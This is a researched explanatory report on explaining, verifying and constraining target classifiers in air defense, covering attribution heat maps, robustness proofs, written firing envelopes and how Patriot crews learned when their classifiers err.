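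*A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) reports that Grad-CAM's highlights spread too widely on radar images and sometimes land on the background, and it presents a method whose highlights stay on the vehicle. But if a network uses the ground, its map should highlight the ground, so a map confined to the vehicle doesn't prove that the method explains the network correctly. Grad-CAM's coarse grid could also partly account for Heiligers and Huizing's six types.

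Attribution methods also disagree with each other. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods in which the median correlation between their rankings was below 0.5. It also notes that many of these methods calculate different quantities, so disagreement alone doesn't show that one of them is wrong.

The most relevant experiment for an accident board is by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks to rely on a false clue, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray or a blurred background. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to judge from explanations whether a network was fit to use. None of the explanation methods helped participants find the clue if they had not been told about it. Some methods also pointed to the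 clue in networks that did not use it.

Heat maps could be harder for a board to interpret on radar echoes than on images. A person can recognize a hospital tag when a map highlights it, but a highlighted stretch of a range profile is a few numbers in a long list. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Puvol-Antón and Hammers (2025) note that most heat-map studies examine one image at a time and assume that a person can see the false clue. Their method instead ranks regions across a whole dataset.

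### Changing the input and watching the label

A heat map implies how the network's output would change if part of the input were different. A board can check this by making the change and running the network again. With the toy learned function, giving the returning jet a valid IFF reply lowers its missile score from 0.55 to 0.06, so the jet would have kept its aircraft label if its transponder had been working.

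In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues trained a network on complete MSTAR radar images, then blacked out regions of the test images and counted how many the network still classified correctly. Shaya instead trained networks on masked images, which measures how much information each region holds. Belloni's test measures which regions a particular trained network uses, and this is the board's question.

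| Vehicle | Whole picture | Vehicle hidden | Clutter hidden | Only vehicle shown | Only clutter shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ZSU anti-aircraft gun | 99% | 4% | 99% | 99% | 4% |
| T-72 tank | 97% | 0% | 17% | 16% | 0% |
| BTR-70 troop carrier | 100% | 29% | 5% | 6% | 70% |
| ZIL truck | 97% | 97% | 34% | 36% | 97% |
| All ten types | 98% | 27% | 33% | 34% | 23% |

The network recognized the anti-aircraft gun from the vehicle itself, but it labeled the truck correctly 97 percent of the time even with no truck in the picture. An average over all ten types would have hidden this difference, which matters to anyone using the network on new terrain.

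An image with a black hole edited into it is unlike anything in the training data, so the hole itself may cause a wrong label. Belloni and colleagues suggest that the network may choose "ZIL" when it is uncertain, which would also explain the 97 percent. If either of two clues is enough for the network to classify an image, hiding only one of them doesn't change the label. With 20 candidate clues, there are 190 pairs to test.

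The board can forecast how often a failure will recur by repeating an edit on many tracks. Suppose it suspects that fuel tanks under the wings made a jet's echo resemble a missile's. It could take 2,000 echoes of friendly jets that the network labels correctly, add simulated tanks to each, and count the labels that change. If 1,400 change to "missile", about 70 percent of jets with those tanks are in danger of being labeled missiles. If only 20 change, the tanks are probably not the reason. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues used the same kind of count, with a cutoff of 85 percent, to confirm which of their networks relied on a planted clue.

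Computers can also search for edits that reveal what a prediction depends on. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) used edits to measure how much each prediction depended on the image and on the accompanying text, and flagged predictions with an unusual balance. In tests with planted shortcuts, this method flagged every image case and 74 percent of the text cases, with no false alarms. A looser threshold caught 81 percent of the text cases but also flagged 4 to 7 percent of normal inputs. Planted shortcuts are strong and clean, so real ones would probably be harder to find.

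A board could therefore explain a network's failure well enough to predict similar ones if it guessed the right property, could edit that property realistically and had the recorded echo. The recording may not exist, as the battalion that shot down the F/A-18 had no working recorders.

### Networks with readable parts

Some researchers try to build the explanation into the network. *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that splits a network's internal features into components that match simple reflecting shapes, such as a cylinder or a corner where three flat plates meet. The last step multiplies each component by a weight and adds the results, as the toy learned function does with speed and descent. A board could then see how much corners and cylinders each contributed to a label.

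Wang and colleagues report accurate recognition on four datasets. But uninterpretable layers still produce the components, so an unfamiliar scene could distort the components before the interpretable sum. *EMWaveNet* (2024) goes further by basing the network itself on the physics of how radar waves travel.

Research on aircraft is behind research on vehicles in this respect. According to *Physics-Driven Semantic Scattering Structure Understanding of Aircraft Target in SAR Images* (2026), no earlier representation linked radar reflections to an aircraft's physical parts and how they fit together.

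### What a robustness proof covers

Formal verification tries to rule out failures beforehand rather than explain them afterward. It does this by proving that a network gives the right label for every input in some region, including inputs nobody has tested.

Verifiers usually check for local robustness. Given an example x₀ with the correct label y₀, a verifier tries to prove that the network outputs y₀ for every input whose values each differ from those of x₀ by at most a chosen amount ε. The attempt can end in a proof, a counterexample, or no conclusion (*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, 2025).

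The toy learned function is easy to verify. The returning jet with a working transponder has z = −2.8. If its speed could be off by 10 m/s, its descent by 10 m/s and its heading by 2 degrees, z could change by at most 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.1. That makes z at most −1.7, so the jet keeps the aircraft label. With a silent transponder, z = 0.2, and the same errors could put it anywhere from −0.9 to 1.3, so the label can flip.

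Deep networks are harder to bound because errors in the limits build up from layer to layer. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the next adds them. The sum is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. A method that tracks only the range of each number computes a range of −2 to 2 for both y₁ and y₂, and so gets −4 to 4 for their sum. If the label is safe whenever the sum is above −3, it is safe for all these inputs, but this method can't prove it.

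A complete verifier resolves such cases by splitting the region into smaller pieces and checking each one. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the size of the network. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) attributes this growth to the problem itself rather than to flaws in current software. It also warns against declaring a network safe because a search found no counterexample.

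People can therefore fully verify only fairly small networks. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) always got a definite answer for networks with one layer of 10 neurons. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) allowed 45 seconds per query, and about 1 percent of queries timed out on a handwritten-digit network and 5 percent on TaxiNet, a network for taxiing aircraft. Vorobyov and Ilyushin checked the accuracy of their computed limits on fully connected networks with up to six layers of 256 neurons, or roughly half a million weights, and also completed a proof on a larger image network. The radar networks in Li and colleagues' comparison had between 0.3 and 27.8 million weights.

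Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, call verification "an open problem". Verifiers can also contain bugs. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, showed that earlier robustness certifiers could wrongly certify an output in some circumstances.

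Even a perfect proof covers only the region around its example. If ε is 2 of 255 brightness steps, the proof covers pictures in which no pixel changes by more than 2 steps. When the hot chimney entered the thermal picture described earlier, the drone's brightness dropped by 127 steps. New ground under a vehicle or a new viewing angle also changes the input far beyond ε. An enemy's new missile has no recorded example for a proof to start from. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that designers care about all the relevant regions, not a single one.

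Proofs are more useful when the inputs are a few physical quantities, because a verifier can cover their whole range. Suppose an army requires that no track with a valid IFF reply, a speed up to 400 m/s and a descent up to 50 m/s ever gets the missile label. The toy learned function violates this requirement when a track with a valid reply flies straight toward the radar at 400 m/s while descending at 50 m/s, which gives z = 1.5 and p = 0.82. A verifier would have found that failure before the classifier was used. If the requirement covers only speeds up to 300 m/s, z never exceeds −0.5, so the function meets it in Kuwait, Poland or anywhere else.

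That guarantee survives distribution shift because it doesn't depend on traffic. But the proof relied on a requirement written in terms of speed and descent. A similar proof for an echo-based network would require a description of every echo a Super Hornet might produce, which nobody can write.

### Repairs that break something else

Once the board knows why an aircraft was mislabeled, engineers can edit one threshold in the toy rule and keep the earlier test results for every track whose label the edit can't change. To fix a network, they usually add examples of the mislabeled aircraft and train it again, and then they have to retest everything.

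An updated classifier can make fewer errors overall and still make new ones. Suppose the old version mislabels 100 of 10,000 recorded tracks and the new one mislabels 80, with 40 errors in common. The update has fixed 60 errors and introduced 40. If most of the 40 involve one aircraft type, its pilots may be worse off than before. Testers can find the new errors by running both versions on the same recordings, but only for conditions the recordings cover.

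There is little public evidence of such regressions in target classifiers. The clearest comes from Shaya's partial libraries, where adding pictures of 30 vehicle types at a new angle made the networks worse at the other ten. For one group of ten, accuracy fell to 2.7 percent. Shaya compared networks trained separately on different data, not successive versions of one fielded network, and accuracy on the ten types was already low without the added pictures. But those pictures were correctly labeled and improved accuracy on the types they showed, so an engineer would have had good reason to include them.

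Retraining can also make a board's finding about one software version wrong for the next. Belloni and colleagues trained the same network design with and without shifted copies of the training pictures. The version trained without them was a few points less accurate and relied more on the background for several vehicles.

### A written envelope around a network

Another kind of repair leaves the network alone and puts written limits on what its label can trigger. Suppose a battery may fire at a supposed missile only if the network's score is at least 0.9 and the track also meets four conditions:

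- It gives no valid IFF reply.
- It is outside the published return corridors.
- It flies at 400 m/s or more, or descends at 50 m/s or more.
- A second radar of a different type confirms that an object is there.

The table shows six invented tracks, none of which replies to IFF. All are outside the corridors except the returning jet.

| Track | Network's label | Written envelope | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
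| Returning jet, 270 m/s, descending at 40 m/s | missile (wrong) | blocks | no shot |
| False track from radar interference | missile (wrong) | blocks, because the second radar sees nothing | no shot |
| Damaged friendly jet, 320 m/s, descending at 70 m/s | missile (wrong) | allows | friendly jet shot at |
| Enemy missile, 350 m/s, descending at 40 m/s | missile (right) | blocks | missile missed |
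| Radar-homing drone, 50 m/s, descending at 20 m/s | missile (right) | blocks | drone missed |
| Enemy missile, 700 m/s, descending at 150 m/s | aircraft (wrong) | allows | missile missed |

The battery never fires at a track outside the envelope, whatever the network outputs, so it can shoot at no more friendly jets than enter the envelope. If one flight in 100 has a silent transponder, one in 5,000 flies outside the corridors at a speed or descent that fits the envelope, and the two are independent, then one flight in 500,000 enters it. Over the 41,000 sorties of 2003, about 0.08 flights would be expected to enter it, which limits the expected number shot at even if the network mislabels every one. A good network would reduce that number further, and retraining can't raise the limit because the envelope stays the same.

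The limit depends on the two rates and assumes they are independent. If battle damage meant that one silent jet in 50 entered the envelope instead of one in 5,000, the limit would rise from 0.08 flights to about eight.

The envelope doesn't limit missed missiles and can add to them, because the battery now misses any missile that either the network or the envelope rejects. If the network misses 2 percent of missiles and the envelope excludes 3 percent, the battery misses up to 5 percent. An enemy who learns the envelope can also design a weapon to stay outside it. To reduce these misses, the battery could send high-scoring tracks outside the envelope to the crew instead of dropping them.

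Further conditions could cover the network's weak spots. One such written limit is Shaya's proposal to refer a case to a person when the viewing angle is far from any training example. The threshold would be partly a guess, because the data have only 15-degree steps and can't show how accuracy changes over smaller gaps.

An envelope works best where simple measurements already separate missiles from aircraft fairly well, which is where a battery least needs a network. To let the network act against the slow drone, the army would have to extend the envelope down to 50 m/s, where helicopters, friendly drones and birds also fly. Many harmless objects would enter the envelope, so it would do little to limit wrong shots.

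## What operators can learn about when a classifier errs

A written envelope and an "unknown" label can both send doubtful tracks to the crew, who must then know when to disbelieve the classifier. They act on a mental model, their working picture of what the classifier does and when it errs.

Suppose a classifier raises 100 missile alarms, 80 for real missiles and 20 for friendly jets. Eighteen of the jets but only four of the missiles are slow tracks on the route back to base. The table compares three invented crews.

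| Crew | Alarms overridden | Friendly jets shot at | Real missiles ignored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never overrides | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Overrides one alarm in five at random | 20 | 16 | 16 |
| Overrides slow tracks on the return route | 22 | 2 | 4 |

The last two crews distrust the classifier about equally often, but only the last one knows where its mistakes are.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) treats a person's knowledge of when a classifier errs as an estimate of its error boundary, which separates the inputs it gets right from those it gets wrong. The paper writes the boundary as a function f(x, h(x)) that is true when the classifier's label h(x) for input x is correct. The person's estimate, or mental model, is a second function m(x′), where x′ is the part of the input the person can see. The person makes good decisions when m agrees with f.

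The error boundary differs from the decision boundary, which separates inputs that get different labels. An operator can learn the toy rule's decision boundary from the rule's text, but to know which of the rule's labels are wrong, the operator also has to know that friendly jets land behind the battery and that their transponders sometimes fail.

### Simple, complex and random errors

Bansal and colleagues used a computer game to test how people learn an error boundary. On each round, a program named Marvin recommended whether to call an object on an assembly line defective. The player could accept the recommendation or press a "compute" button to get the right answer. Accepting good advice paid 4 cents, accepting bad advice cost 16, and pressing the button paid nothing, so accepting made sense only if Marvin was right more than 80 percent of the time on objects of that kind.

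The researchers chose at random which objects were defective, so workers couldn't learn to do the inspection themselves. They could earn money only by learning when Marvin erred. Each condition had 25 workers, recruited online, who saw the result of each choice immediately.

In one version, the adviser, Marvin, erred on every small circle and nothing else. After a costly mistake, one worker learned to override its advice on small red circles. She then lost money on small blue circles and learned to override those, but went back to accepting its advice on a small red one. She worked out the real pattern only after about 45 rounds and at least five wrong decisions.

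Workers earned more when Marvin's errors fitted one condition, such as "red and square", than when they fitted either of two, such as "red and square, or small and circular". Workers generally earned less as the number of visible features grew, because they had more possible patterns to rule out. The paper graphs these results without giving exact scores.

The researchers also made the errors less consistent:

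| Errors on objects that fit the pattern | Errors on all other objects | What workers learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0% | Nearly all chose the best action by the end |
| 85% | 0% | Most learned it, but with more difficulty |
| 70% | 0% | Many distrusted Marvin even when he was right |
| 85% | 15% | About half chose the best action, with almost no improvement |

The last row is the most worrying for air defense, though the payments may explain part of it. Where Marvin was right 85 percent of the time, accepting its advice earned 1 cent on average (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), compared with 4 cents when it was always right, so workers had little to gain from learning the pattern. The researchers also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove people who weren't trying, which probably makes learning look easier than it was.

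A neural network's errors can look random to a crew even when they follow a strict pattern. For example, a network might mislabel jets whose underwing tanks produce a certain echo. The crew sees speed, height and heading but not the echo, so two tracks that look identical on the screen can get different labels. Bansal and colleagues call this representation mismatch.

Written rules have the same problem when an input is hidden from the crew. The crew that shot down the Tornado could see that the track had not replied, but not whether the cause was a missile, a failed transponder or their own missing codes. Crews should still find it easier to learn when a rule errs if it uses only quantities on their screen than to learn when a network that uses the whole echo errs.

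### Updates that undo what a crew has learned

Bansal and colleagues also summarize one of their earlier experiments on software updates. Updating to a more accurate classifier could make the person and the classifier perform worse together if the new version made mistakes where people had learned to trust the old one. They measure backward compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right.

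A high compatibility score can mislead. In the earlier example of 10,000 tracks, an update fixed 60 errors and introduced 40. The new version keeps 9,860 of the old version's 9,900 correct labels, so its compatibility is 99.6 percent. Suppose the crew had learned to catch 90 of the old version's 100 errors, so that ten got through. After the update they still catch 36 of the 40 errors that remain but none of the 40 new ones, so 44 get through, more than four times as many as before, even though the classifier makes a fifth fewer errors. They also keep overriding about 54 labels that the update has corrected.

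Engineers can reduce new errors on cases the old version of a classifier got right by penalizing those errors during training. The penalty may lower accuracy somewhat. Bansal and colleagues argue that a slightly less accurate model can still be the better choice if people can predict its errors.

Editing one rule causes less trouble than retraining a network, because an officer can tell the crew exactly what changed. After retraining, the officer could at best list the differences that testers found. Editing a large set of interacting rules would fall somewhere in between.

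### What Patriot's crews believed

Patriot's readable rules did not give its crews good mental models of the system in 2003. Hawley's 2007 review found that users had been left to believe that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. Operational tests had already shown that it could. Hawley adds that even users who heard about the problem took little effective action.

Early guidance told units not to use Patriot's automatic mode, but crews used it against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War and it seemed to work. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports from that war of near-shootdowns of friendly aircraft, which people blamed on classification and identification problems in automatic mode. Crews could have learned from these incidents, but the Army's success in the war left it more confident in Patriot.

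Training didn't correct the belief either. The American inquiries criticized the Army for teaching "rote drills" instead of judgment, and one concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews with so little training. Hawley describes crews who thought they were ready for combat because they were good at the routines. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's study, complained of operators' "absolute trust in automation".

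The F/A-18 case involved a gap in knowledge about a different part of the system. The tactical director apparently did not know, or had forgotten, what the order to ready the launchers would do. An instructor could have explained the rule behind it in a sentence, and the engineers must have known it.

So the programmers could read the rules, while the crews had a simpler, incorrect picture of the system. Nobody seems to have taught the crews these criteria together with their known errors, so crews may still be able to learn written rules. But the case does undermine the idea that operators will understand a rule just because it is readable. *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*, a study of people playing a game with an AI, similarly proposes that a good mental model requires studying how the system behaves as well as understanding the technology.

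Montgomery argues that people will trust a machine only if they see its actions as predictable, transparent and traceable. Patriot crews trusted their system without knowing much about how it made decisions, while the Aegis operators she interviewed, who also worked with written rules, did not fully trust theirs. Operators of rule-based systems can evidently trust those systems too much or too little, depending on what their service has taught them.

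### Predicting rules and networks

The most direct way to test people's mental model of a classifier is to ask them to predict what it will do, which researchers call forward simulation. In a counterfactual task, people instead say what change to the input would alter the label. For example, an operator might be asked whether a working transponder would have led the classifier to label a track as an aircraft.

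In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) ran both tasks with 340 people over 27,600 trials. Participants predicted how small neural networks would sort wines by quality and mushrooms by edibility, using six measurements of each. One group saw the networks explained as weights, much like the toy learned function, another saw a decision tree of if/then rules, and a third saw both.

Weights helped most with wine, where the measurements combined fairly simply, and rules helped most with mushrooms, where they did not. When participants had to remember the explanation instead of reading it, accuracy fell significantly for rules but not in the same way for weights. Counterfactual questions were harder than forward ones under every kind of explanation. Earlier studies that Bin Rawshan and colleagues review also disagreed about which form people understand better.

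This is some evidence against the assumption that people remember rules more easily than weights. But both kinds of explanation approximated a network, so the study didn't compare a rule-based classifier with a learned one. The participants also weren't trained operators, and a crew that drilled one short rule for months would presumably remember it better.

A heat map is a more common way to explain a network. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested whether people can learn from heat maps when the data means nothing to them, which makes the study more relevant to radar echoes than tests on photographs are. They showed 200 people line graphs that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. A highlight marked the stretch of each line that supposedly decided the class, and the researchers varied how much of the highlight overlapped the true stretch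 (100, 85, 70 or 55 percent). Participants practiced on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer on 20 more without feedback.

People predicted less accurately when the highlights had 70 or 55 percent overlap than when they had 100 percent, and the comparison between 85 and 100 percent was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlights, only some participants did much better than chance. Some who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. People's ratings of their own understanding matched their scores only when the highlights were perfect, so an operator's confidence about a real network's heat map, which is rarely perfect, might be unfounded.

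Neither study gave crews a rule-based classifier and a neural network with the same accuracy on the same tracks and counted how often they correctly overrode each one. That comparison would settle the question for air defense. More generally, *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) reports that little earlier work has compared how different patterns of AI errors affect people who work with the AI.

### Cadets and civilians with an AI adviser

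Automation bias is following a machine's wrong advice, and algorithm aversion is rejecting its correct advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared both tendencies in 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, and 702 university-educated people aged 25 or younger from nine countries.

Each person had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. An AI or a human analyst then usually gave advice, which the researchers had made right or wrong at random, and the person could change the answer. The results below come from the five easier rounds, in which the picture always showed enough to identify the aircraft.

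| Measure | Cadets | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, share of all rounds counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Same, estimated for rounds where the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, share of all rounds counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The estimates in the third row adjust for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI, so the cadets' greater skill at identifying aircraft doesn't fully explain the gap. But the researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become much more familiar, so they can't separate the effect of military training from changes over those three years.

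The last row may not show the algorithm aversion that Kahn and colleagues see in it. They conclude that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice, but their counts seem to include rounds where the AI only confirmed the cadet's first answer, although the paper describes leaving those out. The 236 cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds, and about 44 percent of rounds came with AI advice, which makes roughly 519, close to the published total of 516. If confirming rounds are included, a cadet who was right, got correct advice and kept the answer would count as having rejected it. Much of the 44 percent would then be agreement, and the study would provide little evidence about aversion. The automation-bias result still holds, because a cadet can switch to a wrong answer only after first disagreeing with the advice.

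Kahn and colleagues also cite the USS *Vincennes* as a case of aversion. In their account, Aegis correctly identified the airliner in 1988 and the crew rejected the identification. Jatho and Kroll attribute the error to the reuse of a track identifier. Both could be true, but the first would be a reason to train crews to trust the system more, and the second would be a reason to change the software.

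In one study, researchers described some advisers as extensively tested "under these conditions" and others as still in testing. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often for the well-tested advisers (8.5 against 4.6 percent), while the public barely distinguished between the two. Cadets responded much less to whether the adviser was an AI or a person. Officers who heed a statement about testing can use it well, but it would mislead them if the classifier had been moved somewhere it had never been tested, like General Simpson's missile recognizer.

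Conditions in the experiment were easier than in a Patriot control station. The cadets could check the advice against a picture, and they had good reason to, because the advice was wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation bias errors with aids that are constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varies. The experiment also didn't test errors of omission, where people miss something because the machine raised no alarm, as can happen when a classifier labels a missile an aircraft.

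### Few mistakes to learn from

Workers in Bansal and colleagues' study learned when the AI erred because it erred often and they found out immediately. Air-defense crews, whose job Vane described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", have neither frequent errors nor immediate feedback to learn from.

In 2003, at least 58 of Patriot's roughly 60 batteries never shot down a friendly aircraft, so their crews could not have learned directly from that mistake. Near misses could have taught them something, but only if they discovered that the label was wrong. An operator who sees a missile symbol vanish after ten seconds may never find out whether it was a jet, interference or a real missile that fell short.

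Learning when a classifier errs gets harder as classifiers improve. If a crew sees 50 alarms in a tour and one in ten is false, it meets five false alarms on average, about as many as the factory worker needed. If one in 1,000 is false, about 95 percent of crews finish the tour without meeting any. Those crews learn to treat the classifier as always right, whether it uses rules or a network.

Distribution shift can also make what operators have learned wrong. Suppose a crew learns near the coast that a network's false missile labels mostly come from seabirds. The battery then moves inland, where the false labels mostly come from jets on a landing approach. Operators would keep doubting missile labels on small, slow tracks and trusting the rest. An officer who knew the new flight routes could predict a written rule's new errors, but a network's labels can also change for reasons unrelated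 to the routes, such as an unfamiliar viewing angle.

*Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, 2026) reports that users of a translation system got better with practice at judging when it was wrong, mainly by noticing surface signs of error, and that transcripts of the speech helped them. A bad translation often sounds odd, but a wrong missile symbol looks the same as a correct one. In Patriot, the closest thing to a transcript was the page of track data, including speed, that the officers of Alpha battery checked before they declined to fire.

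Simulators can show operators classifier errors they haven't seen in the field. The Defense Science Board, as Hawley quotes it, recommended training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". A trainer can construct such cases for a written rule from its criteria and the local flight schedule. If the classifier is a network, the trainer can collect recorded or simulated tracks that it mislabels, but these cover only the conditions that somebody has recorded or thought to simulate. Too many false alarms in training could also teach crews to ignore real alarms, so instructors need some estimate of how often errors happen in the field.

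### What a crew could be told in a sentence

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes telling users how an AI performs on particular groups of cases. An air-defense crew needs a short description that points to something they can check. The table gives invented examples.

| Classifier | Sentence for the crew | What they could check | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
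| Toy rule | "Any silent jet coming down toward us shows as a missile, and ours land behind us." | Speed, and whether a friendly jet is due | Doesn't cover false tracks from interference |
| Network | "Nobody has tested it on jets flying straight at the radar, so doubt its missile labels on those." | Heading, and whether a friendly jet is due | Covers almost every track that threatens the battery |
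| Network inside a written envelope | "It can't fire on anything slower than 400 m/s unless you approve, so check those first." | Speed, and whether a friendly jet is due | Doesn't cover a damaged jet in a steep dive |

The first sentence describes the Tornado's situation closely, except that Patriot's real criteria are secret. The second is accurate but much less useful, because a missile aimed at the radar also flies straight at it. If testers found a narrower weakness, such as one type of jet with one type of fuel tank, they could write a better sentence, provided the crew could tell that combination from others.

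How much any of these would help depends on how much time the crew has. A jet flying at 270 m/s from 40 km away takes about 148 seconds to reach the battery, while a missile at 700 m/s takes about 57. If the crew had to launch at least 20 seconds before arrival, they would have about 128 seconds to decide about the jet and 37 about the missile. The toy rule's doubtful tracks are the slow ones, which give the crew the most time, but the network's would include fast ones too.

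The crew would also need to see the sentence while deciding, since Bin Rawshan and colleagues found rules harder to use from memory. It could appear next to the missile symbol whenever a track was slow enough to be a jet. With one minute to decide, as in the British account of the Tornado, the crew could read it, look up the speed and ask whether a friendly aircraft was due. With less than ten seconds, as in Hawley's account, they could do little more than follow a preset default.

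To check whether an aircraft is friendly, a crew also needs a working link to someone who knows the flight schedule. The battery that shot down the Tornado had only an indirect link, so even a crew that doubted the symbol might not have had an answer in time.
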